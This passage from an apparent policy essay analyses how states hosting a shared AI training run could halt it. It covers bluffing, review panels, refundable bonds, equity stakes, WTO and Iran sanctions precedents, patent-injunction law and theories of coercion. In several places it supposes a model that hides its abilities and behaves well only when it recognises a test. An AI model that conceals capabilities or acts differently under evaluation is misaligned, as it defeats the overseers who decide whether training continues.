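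Governments would need longer than an hour to examine a foreign state's claim. Suppose the shared project lets any of its nine members stop the run for 14 days. The halting state must give its reasons in writing within a day. A technical panel, which the members appointed before the run, then examines the latest checkpoint and reports on day 10. On day 14 the run resumes unless at least four members, including the one that stopped it, vote to extend the halt. The table shows what happens under this rule when Norland halts the run over a real danger and when it is bluffing.

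| Day | The model is hiding some of its abilities | Norland is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Norland stops the run, and engineers save a checkpoint | The same |
| 1 | Norland hands over the test results that alarmed it | Norland cites intelligence that it says it cannot share |
| 2–9 | The panel repeats the tests and gets mixed results | The panel finds nothing unusual, and Norland privately asks for $3 billion |
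| 10 | The panel reports that it cannot rule out the danger and needs six more weeks | The panel reports no support for Norland's claim |
| 14 | The halt continues if three other members vote with Norland | No other member votes with Norland, and the run resumes |

A two-week bluff still costs the sponsor $4 billion. If the two sides split that loss evenly, Norland could get $2 billion for calling off the halt, compared with $10 billion for a ten-week halt. The lapse rule therefore removes four fifths of Norland's leverage. But a two-week halt would cost Norland only $0.6 billion as a landlord, so its threat remains believable, and the sponsor would save $1 billion by paying the $3 billion Norland asked for. The sponsor's best reason to refuse is that seven other hosts would see it pay.

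If the danger is real but only two other members are convinced, the run resumes anyway. The members can make this mistake less serious by letting the panel continue its work. Ten weeks of training remain, so a six-week study would finish four weeks before the run does, and a clear result could justify another halt. That halt would come too late if the model had already done its damage.

Fourteen days may be enough for some problems but not others. OpenAI took about six days in September 2026 to find and fix the flaws in its containment. Finding out whether a model is deliberately hiding an ability could take months, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. A longer first halt would catch more real dangers, but each extra week would add $2 billion to the possible cost of a bluff.

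The rule also needs a limit on repeated halts. Eight hosts that each used their 14 days in turn could stop the run for 16 weeks, at a cost of $32 billion. The Energy Charter Treaty deals with a similar problem by letting its secretary-general refuse a dispute that has already gone through conciliation. The Energy Charter Secretariat explains that otherwise the exporting or importing country could keep filing new disputes over the same transit to avoid a settlement. Members of the training run could similarly require new evidence for each new halt. They shouldn't ban a second halt altogether, because the model becomes more capable as training continues and new dangers may appear.

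The members also need a rule for inconclusive votes. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical staff to convince the board that continuing was safe, and a run would stop at its main checkpoints unless a supermajority voted to continue. This suits a board of independent experts, but on a board of governments, a minority could withhold its approval until it got something in return, which would recreate the veto the members were trying to limit.

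### Reasons, experts and demands

A duty to give reasons forces a host to commit to an explanation that engineers can check, though the host can still lie. It also makes it harder for the host to cite a new danger each time the engineers deal with the last one. The World Trade Organization has a mild version of this duty. According to *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*, a member that objects to a ruling must explain why in writing at least 10 days before the meeting that considers the ruling.

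The duty is hardest on an honest host whose evidence comes from a secret source. In the table, the bluffing Norland cites intelligence that it can't share, but a sincere government might have to say the same thing. Letting a few panel members with security clearances see the evidence would help, but the host would still have to trust them, and some intelligence agencies would rather lose the vote than reveal a source.

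A panel reduces both errors only if it can tell real dangers from invented ones. Suppose it supports 90% of real alarms and 20% of bluffs, and the members always follow its advice. A bluff that aims for a ten-week halt then costs the sponsor $7.2 billion on average, instead of $20 billion: $4 billion for the first two weeks, plus a 20% chance of losing another $16 billion. But the panel also rejects one real alarm in ten. It needs access to the model, which the sponsor controls, so a sponsor in a hurry could defeat an honest alarm by handing over evidence slowly. One remedy is to stop the 14-day clock until the panel has what it asked for.

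The members could also forbid a host to link a halt to unrelated demands. During a halt, Norland could ask for test results, a repair or closer monitoring, but not for money or a lower tariff on its salmon. This limit reduces safety very little, because a government that fears the model doesn't need money or trade concessions to address that fear. But the limit is easy to evade. Norland can make its demand in private, or the sponsor's diplomats can guess what it wants and offer it unprompted. The limit also has no effect on a host that is stalling, since that host makes no demands.

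### When a member obstructs the procedure

Several of these limits change what happens if governments fail to agree. Two older arrangements did this, and in both cases governments that disliked the result blocked something else.

Before 1995, a country that lost a dispute under the world trade rules could block the ruling. As *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* explains, a ruling needed the consent of every member, including the loser. The new World Trade Organization reversed the rule, so that a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Because the winner would have to agree too, adoption became practically automatic. Lawyers call this reverse consensus, or negative consensus.

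Reverse consensus covered the WTO's rulings but not the appointment of its judges. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* kept ordinary consensus as the general rule for decisions of the body that oversees disputes, which let the United States disable the appeal court by blocking appointments.

A shared project could apply reverse consensus to halts in either direction, but both versions are extreme. If a halt stands until every member votes to end it, the halting state can keep it in force alone, so its veto is unlimited. If a halt ends unless every member votes to keep it, the sponsor can always end it, so the veto is worthless. A useful rule has to fall between the two, like the four votes in Norland's case.

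The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a similar reversal for a safety purpose. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore them if Iran broke the agreement, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. The negotiators therefore created the snapback. Once a signatory reports a serious breach, the old sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes within 30 days to continue the relief (UN News, 2025). A veto could therefore bring the sanctions back by blocking continued relief, but it could not prevent their return.

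France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They were using a threat to bargain, and Russia called it "the language of blackmail and intimidation", as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records. Every demand concerned Iran's nuclear programme, so a ban on unrelated demands would not have prevented that dispute.

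On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September and Iran's allies on the Council could not prevent it, as the mechanism's designers had intended.

They could still obstruct oversight of the sanctions. Russia and China denied that the snapback had legally happened. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that in June 2026 several Council members complained that the committee overseeing the sanctions could not work normally. The secretary-general had proposed experts to monitor the sanctions, but they were never approved. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed a resolution to renew the experts' mandate, although 11 of the 15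 members supported it. According to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), the sanctions remained in effect, but without the independent panel that was supposed to report violations.

For a shared run, a snapback would let one worried state end the permission to train after 30 days unless the members voted to renew it. If that vote had to be unanimous, the sponsor's allies could not outvote a state that was honestly alarmed. But any member could also use the threat of a halt to extort the others, with a month to negotiate before the halt began. Iran's case suggests that the trigger would probably work, but that steps that still need cooperation, such as inspections to confirm that the machines have stopped, might not.

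The record of both bodies suggests appointing the technical panel, with substitutes, before the sponsor starts spending, and letting the members serve until the run ends. A government that later disliked their conclusions could not then block an appointment. It could still refuse them visas or deny them access to its data centre, but the agreement could count such a refusal as a vote against that government's position. Norland's halt would therefore lapse if Norland kept the panel out, and continue if the sponsor did.

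### Spare machines

Spare capacity limits the leverage a host gains from being able to withdraw its site, and nobody has to judge the host's motive. For the 1-gigawatt project with $30 billion of equipment, the hardware to replace a site with 6.25% of the chips would cost about $1.9 billion. The project could earn money by using the spare chips to answer users' questions until the run needed them.

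The spares also let the project bypass a halt called out of real concern for safety. If Norland closes its site because it fears the model, engineers can load the checkpoint elsewhere and continue training without addressing the fear. The project would be protected against needless halts, but Norland could no longer stop the training and would learn about its progress only from the news.

A shared key could restore some of the protection. If MacAskill's six-of-nine rule covered checkpoints, the project could restart on spare machines after one host withdrew, but not if four founders refused to unlock the checkpoint. Four founders could also block an extension that needs six signatures, but a shared key would act faster because the founders would decide when the run stopped instead of waiting for a permission to expire.

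However, the machines at the other sites may have a working copy of the model in memory and not need the checkpoint. The chips would have to stop when a site left and restart only after receiving a new approval, which requires the same kind of secure hardware as the flexHEG proposal. Until that hardware exists, engineers at the remaining sites could continue the run regardless of what the founders had agreed.

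A stop-all switch would halt the spare machines too, unless the sponsor kept some beyond the switch's reach. If the sponsor also had a checkpoint it could read, it could restart the run on those machines whenever it liked. The other members' veto would then last only as long as the sponsor chose to respect it. A fee or bond for each halt would discourage bluffs without giving the sponsor a way around the switch.

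## Can a veto be given a price?

A fee for halting would let Norland stop the run for any reason, provided it paid. The members could instead let the sponsor continue over Norland's objection if the sponsor paid compensation. That could make a safety halt impossible, because the sponsor could pay to override it, whereas a fee for halting would only make one expensive.

### Consent or damages

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguished property rules from liability rules, and lawyers still use the distinction. Under a property rule, or more plainly a "consent rule", others can get a right only by buying it from its holder, who can refuse any price. A liability rule, or "damages rule", lets others override the right if they pay what a court or another outside body thinks it is worth.

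A consent rule works badly when many people must agree. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a town's 100,000 citizens would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total, for a park. The land's 1,000 owners value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total. But if enough owners hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference, their combined demands will exceed $10 million and the town will get no park. A government that can force owners to sell avoids this problem, though it may underpay an owner who really values a plot at $12,000.

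Calabresi and Melamed then considered a factory that pollutes its neighbour's air. The law could give the right to either side and protect it with either rule, which makes four combinations.

| Who has the right | Factory and neighbour | Sponsor and host |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour or host, with a consent rule | The factory must buy permission to pollute | The sponsor must buy permission to continue |
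| Neighbour or host, with a damages rule | The factory may pollute, and pays for the harm | The sponsor may continue, and pays for the harm |
| Factory or sponsor, with a consent rule | The neighbour must buy a stop, at the factory's price | The host must buy a halt, at the sponsor's price |
| Factory or sponsor, with a damages rule | The neighbour may stop the factory, and pays for its losses | The host may stop the run, and pays for the losses |

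A shared run with a stop-all switch belongs in the top row, and charging a fee for halts would move it to the bottom row. Calabresi and Melamed discussed the bottom row, which earlier legal writers had overlooked, but they thought courts would struggle to apply its rule, because a factory usually has many neighbours and each would rather let the others pay to stop it.

Requiring a host state to compensate the project in full for halting a shared run would prevent nearly every honest halt as well as the bluffs. Suppose a two-week halt costs the project $4 billion and has a 1% chance of preventing $1 trillion of damage. The halt is worth making because it saves the world $10 billion on average. But if the host, Norland, would suffer only a hundredth of the damage, the halt is worth $0.1 billion to Norland, which will not pay $4 billion for it. A workable fee must be much smaller than the project's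 loss, or be refunded if the host had good reason to act.

### Paying to continue

Letting the sponsor pay to continue the run despite Norland's veto would end hold-up, because Norland would receive compensation for any harm it suffered and nothing for its power to obstruct. This would suit a dispute over cooling water or electricity prices, where a panel can measure the harm and the sponsor can compensate Norland for it.

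Letting the sponsor continue and pay damages afterwards does not suit irreversible harm. Suppose the sponsor has $100 billion, and continuing for the next two weeks carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The sponsor can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected bill is $1 billion, while waiting would cost it $4 billion. It therefore continues, even though the expected harm is $10 billion. Setting higher damages would not change this, because the sponsor could not pay them. Making it pay in advance might, but the panel would then have to estimate the risk, which is what the governments are arguing about. And if the harm included mass deaths, no payment could undo it.

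Calabresi and Melamed thought the law should forbid the sale of some rights. One of their reasons was that future generations might inherit a hazardous environment they were "powerless to reverse". If the members treated a veto this way, Norland could use its switch but could not accept anything for leaving it alone. Norland could evade this rule as easily as a ban on unrelated demands.

### What the threat of a stoppage is worth

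Patent law is a useful comparison because American courts moved from a consent rule towards a damages rule in 2006, and researchers have studied what followed. A patent owner who wins a lawsuit can ask for damages and for an injunction, an order to stop using the invention. If courts grant injunctions automatically, the owner of a patent on one small feature has a veto over the whole product.

Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, modelled how much that veto is worth. In their example, a patented feature adds V = $1 to the value of a product on which the manufacturer earns a margin of M = $10. If the chance that a court would uphold the patent is θ = 40%, and the two sides bargain as equals (B = 0.5), a reasonable royalty is

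θ × B × V = 0.4 × 0.5 × $1 = $0.20 per unit.

An injunction would cost the manufacturer more than the feature. It would have to redesign the product, at a cost of C = 20% of the feature's value, or $0.20 per unit. While it did so it would be off the market and lose L = 10% of its sales, along with the other $9 of margin on each, which averages $0.90 per unit. The amount at stake rises from $1 to $2.10, and the royalty from $0.20 to $0.42. As a fraction of the reasonable royalty, the overcharge is

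C + L × (M − V)/V = 0.2 + 0.1 × 9 = 110%.

The patent owner earns most of the overcharge from parts of the product it did not invent. Even if an equally good free alternative existed, so that the patented feature added no value, the owner could still get $0.24 per unit. A state that hosts only a few of the chips but can halt the whole run can likewise charge for the value of everyone else's chips. Lemley and Shapiro found that the problem shrinks if courts delay injunctions until the manufacturer has had time to redesign its product. Spare machines help a sponsor in a similar way, by reducing the time lost if a host halts the run.

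Bargaining early helps a manufacturer less when the patent may be invalid. A manufacturer that designs around a patent gives up the feature for certain, even though a court might have found the patent invalid. It may therefore pay as much for a patent with a 50% chance of surviving in court as for one certain to survive, which is double the reasonable royalty. A sponsor could similarly overpay a host whose legal right to close a foreign company's data centre is doubtful.

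Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP funded Lemley and Shapiro's research. These companies sell the kind of complex product the model describes and would gain from weaker injunctions. The algebra is sound regardless of who funded it, but we can't tell from it how often real patent owners bargain this way.

### The eBay decision and its effects

MercExchange owned a patent on an electronic marketplace and failed to agree on a licence with eBay. A jury found that eBay had infringed the patent. The trial judge refused an injunction, but an appeals court reversed that decision because its practice was to grant injunctions in all but exceptional cases.

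The U.S. Supreme Court's *eBay Inc. et al. v. MercExchange, L. L. C* (2006) unanimously rejected the appeals court's rule. To get an injunction, a patent owner must now show that it has suffered an injury money cannot repair, that damages would be inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that one would not harm the public interest. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, warned about companies that use the threat of an injunction "simply for undue leverage in negotiations". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three, stressed that courts had long granted injunctions in most patent cases because a right to exclude is hard to protect with money.

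Requiring proof of irreparable injury would help distinguish some of Norland's possible motives. A government that fears a catastrophe can meet the requirement, but one that demands a larger share of the revenue cannot, because its demand shows that money would satisfy it. A host that hides such a demand could still claim irreparable harm, as a bluffing host would anyway.

Before the Supreme Court's 2006 eBay decision, US courts granted permanent injunctions in 94% to 100% of the cases where they found patent infringement, according to studies cited in *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases* (Acri, 2024). *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (Seaman, 2016) examined contested requests over the seven and a half years after the decision. Courts granted 72.5% of them overall, but only 16% of those from companies that make their money by enforcing or licensing patents. Other patent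 owners succeeded 80% of the time. Seaman concluded that the lower courts had in effect adopted a rule against owners that don't compete with the infringer, although the Supreme Court had warned against such categorical rules.

Many patent owners also stopped asking for injunctions after eBay. Acri, whose work had a grant from the Hudson Institute's Forum for Intellectual Property, compared cases from 2000 to 2023. Relative to the years before eBay, requests for permanent injunctions fell by 87% among owners that make no products and by 65% among companies that do. A price on halts could similarly discourage hosts from attempting safety halts, and nobody would record the ones they decided not to attempt.

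The effect on innovation seems to have been small or positive. Mezzanotti's *Roadblock to Innovation* (2021) compared companies more and less exposed to patent lawsuits and found that innovation generally increased after the decision. A later study of start-ups founded between 2002 and 2005, described in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Helmers and Love on Injunctions and Venture Capital* (2026), found no increase in shutdowns and no loss of later funding, but it found that medical technology start-ups with patents became less likely to get a first round of venture capital. *Patent remedies and technology licensing* (2023) also found that small firms have more trouble profiting from their inventions through licences.

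Several critics doubt that patent hold-up was ever common. In *An Empirical Examination of Patent Hold-Up*, Haber, Levine and Galetovic studied industries, such as mobile phones, that rely on patents essential to a technical standard. If hold-up were serious, quality-adjusted prices in these industries should fall slowly, and court decisions that weaken patent owners should speed up innovation. They found neither, and prices fell faster in these industries than anywhere else in the American economy. This is good evidence that hold-up did not stop progress in electronics, but prices might have fallen even faster without it.

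Galetovic and Haber (2017) also argue in *The Fallacies of Patent-Holdup Theory* that the theory confuses hold-up with ordinary monopoly pricing. The distinction matters for hosts because a country with the only large supply of cheap electricity can ask for a high price before anyone has built anything, and a fee for halts would not affect that price. In *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement*, Sidak (2008) criticizes Lemley and Shapiro for neglecting the harm from weakening injunctions, such as less innovation in the long run. Elhauge (2008) goes further in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?*, arguing that the royalties these models predict are often too low.

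The studies of eBay address Sidak's argument better than that of Haber and colleagues. They suggest that courts could take away most of the veto without much damage to innovation, but they do not show how much owners had been abusing it.

In May 2026 a Texas judge refused to stop Samsung from using technology that belonged to Collision Communications, a company that makes no products. The judge accepted that Collision had suffered harm that money could not repair, but gave more weight to the public interest and the hardship an injunction would cause Samsung (Crouch 2026, *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways*). Collision has appealed (Law360, *Federal Circuit Told Injunction Against Samsung Is Warranted*). The US government had argued in the case that patent owners like Collision can deserve injunctions. Mullin (2026), in *The Justice Department Wants To Give Patent Trolls More Power*, sees this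 as an attempt to restore their leverage. Europe's new Unified Patent Court still grants injunctions almost automatically (Comparative Patent Remedies 2026, *Fusco and Sterzi on Patent Injunctions in Europe*).

A panel that followed the Texas judge could agree that Norland's fear was well founded and still let the run continue because a halt would cost too much. That may be reasonable for a patent, since a wrong decision costs an inventor some money and Collision had already won $445 million. But a wrong decision about a dangerous model might be impossible to correct. The patent evidence therefore supports making a host pay for abusing its switch, but is weak support for letting the sponsor pay to override it.

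### A refundable bond

Suppose that a host must deposit a sum F before it can stop the run. A panel then reviews the evidence. It returns the whole deposit with probability r₁ if the danger was real, and with probability r₀ if it was not. A host that bluffs loses (1 − r₀)F on average, so a bluff that would bring in G is not worth making if

(1 − r₀)F > G.

An honest halt costs the host (1 − r₁)F on average. With F = $500 million, G = $300 million, r₀ = 0.2 and r₁ = 0.9, that is 0.1 × $500 million = $50 million. A bluff costs 0.8 × $500 million = $400 million on average, more than the $300 million the host could gain from it.

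How well the deposit works depends on the gap between r₁ and r₀. To deter the bluff, the deposit must be larger than G/(1 − r₀). The next table shows how the cost to an honest host rises as the panel gets worse.

| Refund if the danger is real | Refund if it is not | Smallest deposit that deters | Average cost of an honest halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | $375 million | $38 million |
| 80% | 40% | $500 million | $100 million |
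| 70% | 60% | $750 million | $225 million |
| 50% | 50% | $600 million | $300 million |

*For a bluff worth $300 million.*

In the bottom row, the panel is no more accurate than a coin toss. The bond therefore taxes all halts equally, and any deposit large enough to deter a bluff costs an honest host just as much on average.

Even a good panel can penalize an honest host that is unsure whether the model is dangerous. Suppose Norland thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. Norland's chance of a refund is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%, so it expects to lose $365 million, almost as much as a bluffer would. Yet a two-week halt can be worthwhile when the chance of preventing a trillion-dollar disaster is only 0.4%. The panel should therefore ask whether the evidence justified the halt when the host made it, and refund the host if the alarm was reasonable but turned out to be false. This is harder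 to judge than whether the model was dangerous, and it makes it easier for a clever bluffer to get a refund.

The deposit must also increase with the amount a state can extract by halting the run. A two-week halt might bring Norland $2 billion, so the deposit would have to exceed 2/0.8 = $2.5 billion, and an honest halt would cost $250 million on average. Norland could demand $35 billion by threatening to refuse forever, and deterring that would take a deposit of almost $44 billion. No small state could raise that much, so a bond is practical only if other rules already keep halts short.

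Norland might also make its demand before it halts the run. If the sponsor pays at once, Norland never posts a deposit. The bond still makes the threat more expensive to carry out, and so less believable, but it protects less here than the inequality implies. The members could require a standing deposit from the start of the run and confiscate it for a proven demand as well as for a groundless halt.

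The forfeited money should go to a third party, such as a fund for safety research. If it went to the sponsor, which controls much of the evidence, the sponsor would profit from making Norland's alarm look baseless.

American courts use a similar device when a company asks for a preliminary injunction to stop a competitor before trial. Federal rules generally require the company to post a bond, which pays for the competitor's losses if the court later decides that it should not have granted the injunction. According to Law360's *Samsung Seeks $1B Bond If Pictiva's Injunction Bid Granted*, Samsung asked a judge to reject a ban on some of its televisions, or at least to make the patent owner, Pictiva, post a $1 billion bond.

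A court sets the bond based on what the other side could lose. For a two-week halt of the shared run, that would be $4 billion, and with the better panel an honest host would lose an average of $400 million. A court can also refuse the injunction until the company has posted its bond, but a host with a working switch can halt the run without anyone's permission. The federal rule does not require the US government to post a bond, so a government that demands this security from others may exempt itself.

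### Giving both sides something to lose

A bond restrains only the host, but the sponsor can cheat too, by refusing to share the finished model. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, described how business partners can support a deal by exchanging valuable assets as hostages. Such commitments tend to appear where partners have made specialised investments that they can't reverse, which is also where threats are most useful.

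Norland and the sponsor could each deposit $5 billion with a neutral bank. Norland would lose its deposit if it stopped the run without good reason, and the sponsor would lose its deposit if Norland had not received the finished model within 30 days. The sponsor's deposit would make Norland less likely to stop the run in the last weeks, when a host that expects to be excluded has the most reason to do so.

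The best hostage is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it, because the holder might otherwise invent a breach to keep it. Cash is worth as much to the holder as to the giver, so neither government should hold the deposits. A shared run also creates a hostage that nobody negotiated. Norland hosts 6.25% of the chips, which puts about $1.9 billion of other people's machines on its territory.

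Equity works without a panel, because a host that owns part of the project shares the loss from every halt. The stake has to be large, however. Over two weeks Norland loses $0.6 billion in hosting income and goodwill, plus its share s of the project's $4 billion loss. To outweigh a $2 billion payment,

4s + 0.6 > 2,

so s must be above 35%, and eight hosts cannot each own 35% of anything. A host whose rival programme gains $1.2 billion from each week of delay would need more than 45%.

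A smaller stake can still reduce the deposit. A host that owns 10% loses $1 billion over two weeks, so the deposit has to offset only the remaining $1 billion, and $1.25 billion would be enough. But an owner loses money whatever its reason for halting the run. A 35% owner that stopped the run because of a real danger would bear $1.4 billion of the project's loss and get no refund. It would also profit from the finished model, so its ministers would have a reason to doubt their own scientists.

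Companies that own a joint venture often agree on a buy-sell clause in case they fall out. One partner names a price, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. Suppose Norland owns 20% of a project worth $100 billion and the sponsor owns the rest. If Norland names less than $1 billion for each 1%, the sponsor can buy Norland's stake cheaply, and if it names more, the sponsor can sell its own stake for more than it is worth. Norland therefore does best to name a fair price.

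This clause could end a quarrel over money in days, without anyone having to judge who was right. But Norland would have sold only its shares. The data centre would still be in Norland, and the sponsor would have to ensure that the sale included the switch and the key share. If Norland had stopped the run out of fear, the clause would also let the sponsor pay to remove the objection, which carries all the dangers of paying to continue. The members would have to suspend the clause during a safety review.

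### Poor hosts, rich hosts and hosts that refuse to pay

A deposit of $500 million is more than eight times the annual rent of $60 million that Kyrgyzstan obtained for its air base in 2009. A government that poor might keep quiet about a danger rather than risk the money. Lowering the deposit for poor hosts would not solve the problem, because their switches are as powerful as anyone else's. With a $50 million deposit, a bluff that could earn $300 million would cost only $40 million.

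Building up the deposit from the host's income would be better. Norland earns $5 billion a year from hosting, so the project could collect $500 million by withholding a little over five weeks of payments. The others could also give a poor host shares in return for land and electricity. A rich ally might lend the deposit, but so might a competitor that wanted the run stopped. Buy-sell clauses are the worst choice for a poor host. The sponsor could name half the fair price, knowing that Norland could not find $40 billion to buy the other 80%, and Norland would have to sell its $20 billion stake for $10 billion.

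Rich hosts may treat the deposit as a fee for halting the run. A host with a rival programme and a 5% stake in the project gains $2.4 billion from a two-week delay. It loses $0.6 billion in hosting income and goodwill and $0.2 billion on its stake, so it could forfeit a $0.4 billion deposit and still be $1.2 billion ahead. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported a similar effect on a small scale in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now felt they were paying for the extra time.

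Calabresi and Melamed explain that the law penalizes thieves beyond the value of what they steal because they could otherwise turn any consent rule into a damages rule. The members could likewise penalize a rich host by doubling its deposit after each groundless halt or suspending its access to the model. An equity stake may not restrain such a host if it values a military lead more than its investment. A buy-sell clause could even help the host, which could stop the run and name a low price, leaving the sponsor to sell cheaply or buy a project that it might be unable to restart.

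A government can also refuse to pay. Courts in other countries generally cannot seize property that a foreign government uses for public purposes, so a fine imposed after a halt may be worth little. A deposit already held by a neutral bank is much safer. Engineers could also design the switch to work only while the deposit is in place, but a government could get around that by cutting off the electricity. The host must also trust the bank, and the freezing of Russian assets in Belgium showed governments that they can lose access to money they keep abroad.

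If the bank kept Norland's $500 million, Norland could respond by seizing the $1.9 billion of machines. Norland would come out ahead unless the chips needed regular signed updates from the other members, without which the machines would soon stop working.

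## When is asking for concessions extortion, and is the veto worth keeping?

A bank should keep Norland's deposit only if Norland has done something wrong, and not every demand made under threat of a halt is wrong. A government that will stop the run unless the sponsor repeats a safety test is using its switch as the designers intended, but one that demands the sponsor drop a tariff on salmon seems to be abusing it. Both governments are threatening to halt the run unless the sponsor does what they ask.

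### Threats, offers and the baseline

The philosopher Robert Nozick began the modern debate about coercion in 1969. In simplified form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he held that one party coerces another if it credibly says it will make some choice worse for the other, and the other avoids that choice partly for that reason. But ordinary trade can look much the same, since a travel agent will give you a holiday only if you pay, just as a robber will leave you unharmed only if you pay.

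Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. Refusing the travel agent leaves you no worse off than the baseline, so the agent has made an offer, while refusing the robber gets you hurt, so the robber has made a threat. Norland might combine the two by promising cheaper electricity if the sponsor agrees and a halt if it refuses. This still counts as a threat, because refusing would leave the sponsor worse off.

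The baseline can be what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a task. Compared with the usual day, this is an offer, but it is really a threat because nobody should be beaten or enslaved. Similarly, if Norland had halted every previous run for two weeks, it could present an uninterrupted run as a favour.

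When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one that the recipient prefers. That would not work for a shared run, because the sponsor would probably prefer an uninterrupted run even if the model were dangerous. In 1987 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed a better test, in which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, often because the other side would violate the recipient's rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

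Whether the second condition is met depends on how much of the run the host can stop. Suppose Norland demands $3 billion. If it can withdraw only its own 6.25% of the chips, a ten-week halt costs about $1.3 billion, so the sponsor can reasonably refuse. If it can stop every site, the halt costs $20 billion, and the sponsor may see no alternative to paying. The demand is equally wrong in both cases, but it is coercive only if Norland can stop every site.

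In a shared run, a host that asks for concessions is bargaining fairly if it is entitled to withhold the consent it offers in return, and committing extortion if it threatens a halt it has no right to make. What a host is entitled to do depends largely on the agreement, which might allow vetoes only for safety reasons or for any reason.

### Three demands

Norland's scientists find signs that the model is hiding some of its abilities, and Norland says it will stop the run unless the sponsor tests the model again. Norland had the right to stop the run anyway, so this is fair bargaining, however much pressure it puts on the sponsor. Some philosophers would still call it coercive. As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, they define coercion without reference to right and wrong, so a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him, but legitimately.

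However, the tests must fit the danger. If Norland insisted that only its own state laboratory could run them, using a full copy of the weights, its real aim might be to get the model. The sponsor could find out by offering tests at a laboratory that both sides trust.

A demand for a fair share of the benefits is harder to judge. If the sponsor promised Norland 5% of the revenue and is withholding it, Norland is asking only for what it is owed. But a halt that costs $2 billion a week may be out of proportion to a payment dispute that an arbitrator could settle. International law lets a state respond to a broken promise by suspending some of its own obligations, but the response must be proportionate to the injury.

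If Norland agreed to 5% and now wants 15%, the sponsor is entitled to the deal Norland signed, and the demand is both hold-up and extortion. Norland's best defence is that the original deal was unfair. The philosopher David Zimmerman described a destitute person on an island who is offered work for a pittance. The offer looks like an improvement, but Zimmerman considered it coercive if the employer keeps the person there, for instance by preventing anyone from building boats. The United States would be acting similarly if it blocked a country's access to advanced chips and then offered it a tiny share of a joint project. If that country later demanded more, it might only be recovering what it could have obtained in a free negotiation. A country that couldn't have afforded its own AI programme anyway can't use this defence.

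The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mention that Wertheimer accepted several baselines, depending on what is at issue. An arbitrator deciding whether Norland broke its agreement would use the 5% as the baseline, while governments negotiating the next agreement could ask whether 5% was ever fair.

The salmon tariff is the clearest case of extortion if the veto exists for safety only. Under some American extortion laws, union leaders may threaten a strike to win higher wages for their members, but not to get a personal payment, because they hold that power on the members' behalf. Norland likewise holds its switch on behalf of everyone a dangerous model could harm.

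Suppose instead that the agreement lets Norland refuse for any reason. Norland would then be threatening to do something it has a right to do. Berman (2011) treats such threats as a separate puzzle in *Blackmail*. It may be permissible to tell a woman that her husband is having an affair, but most people think it wrong to demand $10,000 from the husband for keeping quiet. Kiener reports one explanation, that the threatened act is "unduly connected" to the demand.

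Nozick had another explanation. If your neighbour wants to put up a building and you pay them to drop the plan, you both gain from the deal. But if they made the plan only so that you would pay them to drop it, you have paid to escape a problem that would not otherwise exist. A halt over salmon is like the second plan, because Norland would never have considered it without the prospect of a concession.

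Berman doubts that this alone justifies making blackmail a crime, and argues that the demand matters as evidence of motive. Someone who will keep a secret for money probably has no good reason to reveal it. Similarly, a government that would let a supposedly dangerous run resume in return for higher fish exports probably doesn't think the run is very dangerous. The demand is good evidence but not proof, since a town may accept compensation for a waste site that it sincerely considers a small risk.

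Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, objects to giving motive so much weight. Westen thinks the hardest cases remain crimes because people blame anyone whose purpose is to do harm, even someone who reasonably believes the harm is the lesser evil, and that lawmakers misapply this idea. For a shared run, the objection suggests looking first at the evidence about the model. If the evidence justifies a halt, the run should stop even if Norland's ministers hope to profit, and the members can punish the private demand separately.

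| Demand under threat of a halt | Veto for safety only | Veto for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better tests for a danger the host believes in | Fair | Fair |
| A promised share that the sponsor is withholding | Fair only if milder remedies fail | Fair |
| A larger share than the host agreed to | Extortion | Allowed, but still hold-up |
| A lower tariff on salmon | Extortion | Disputed |

The sponsor also remains responsible for what it gives up. Kiener describes a view on which you may damage a car to save your arm, but may not kill someone to save your flowers. A sponsor could reasonably drop a tariff to save its run, but could not justify handing over a dangerous model's weights without any security.

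### Consent and protection against seizure

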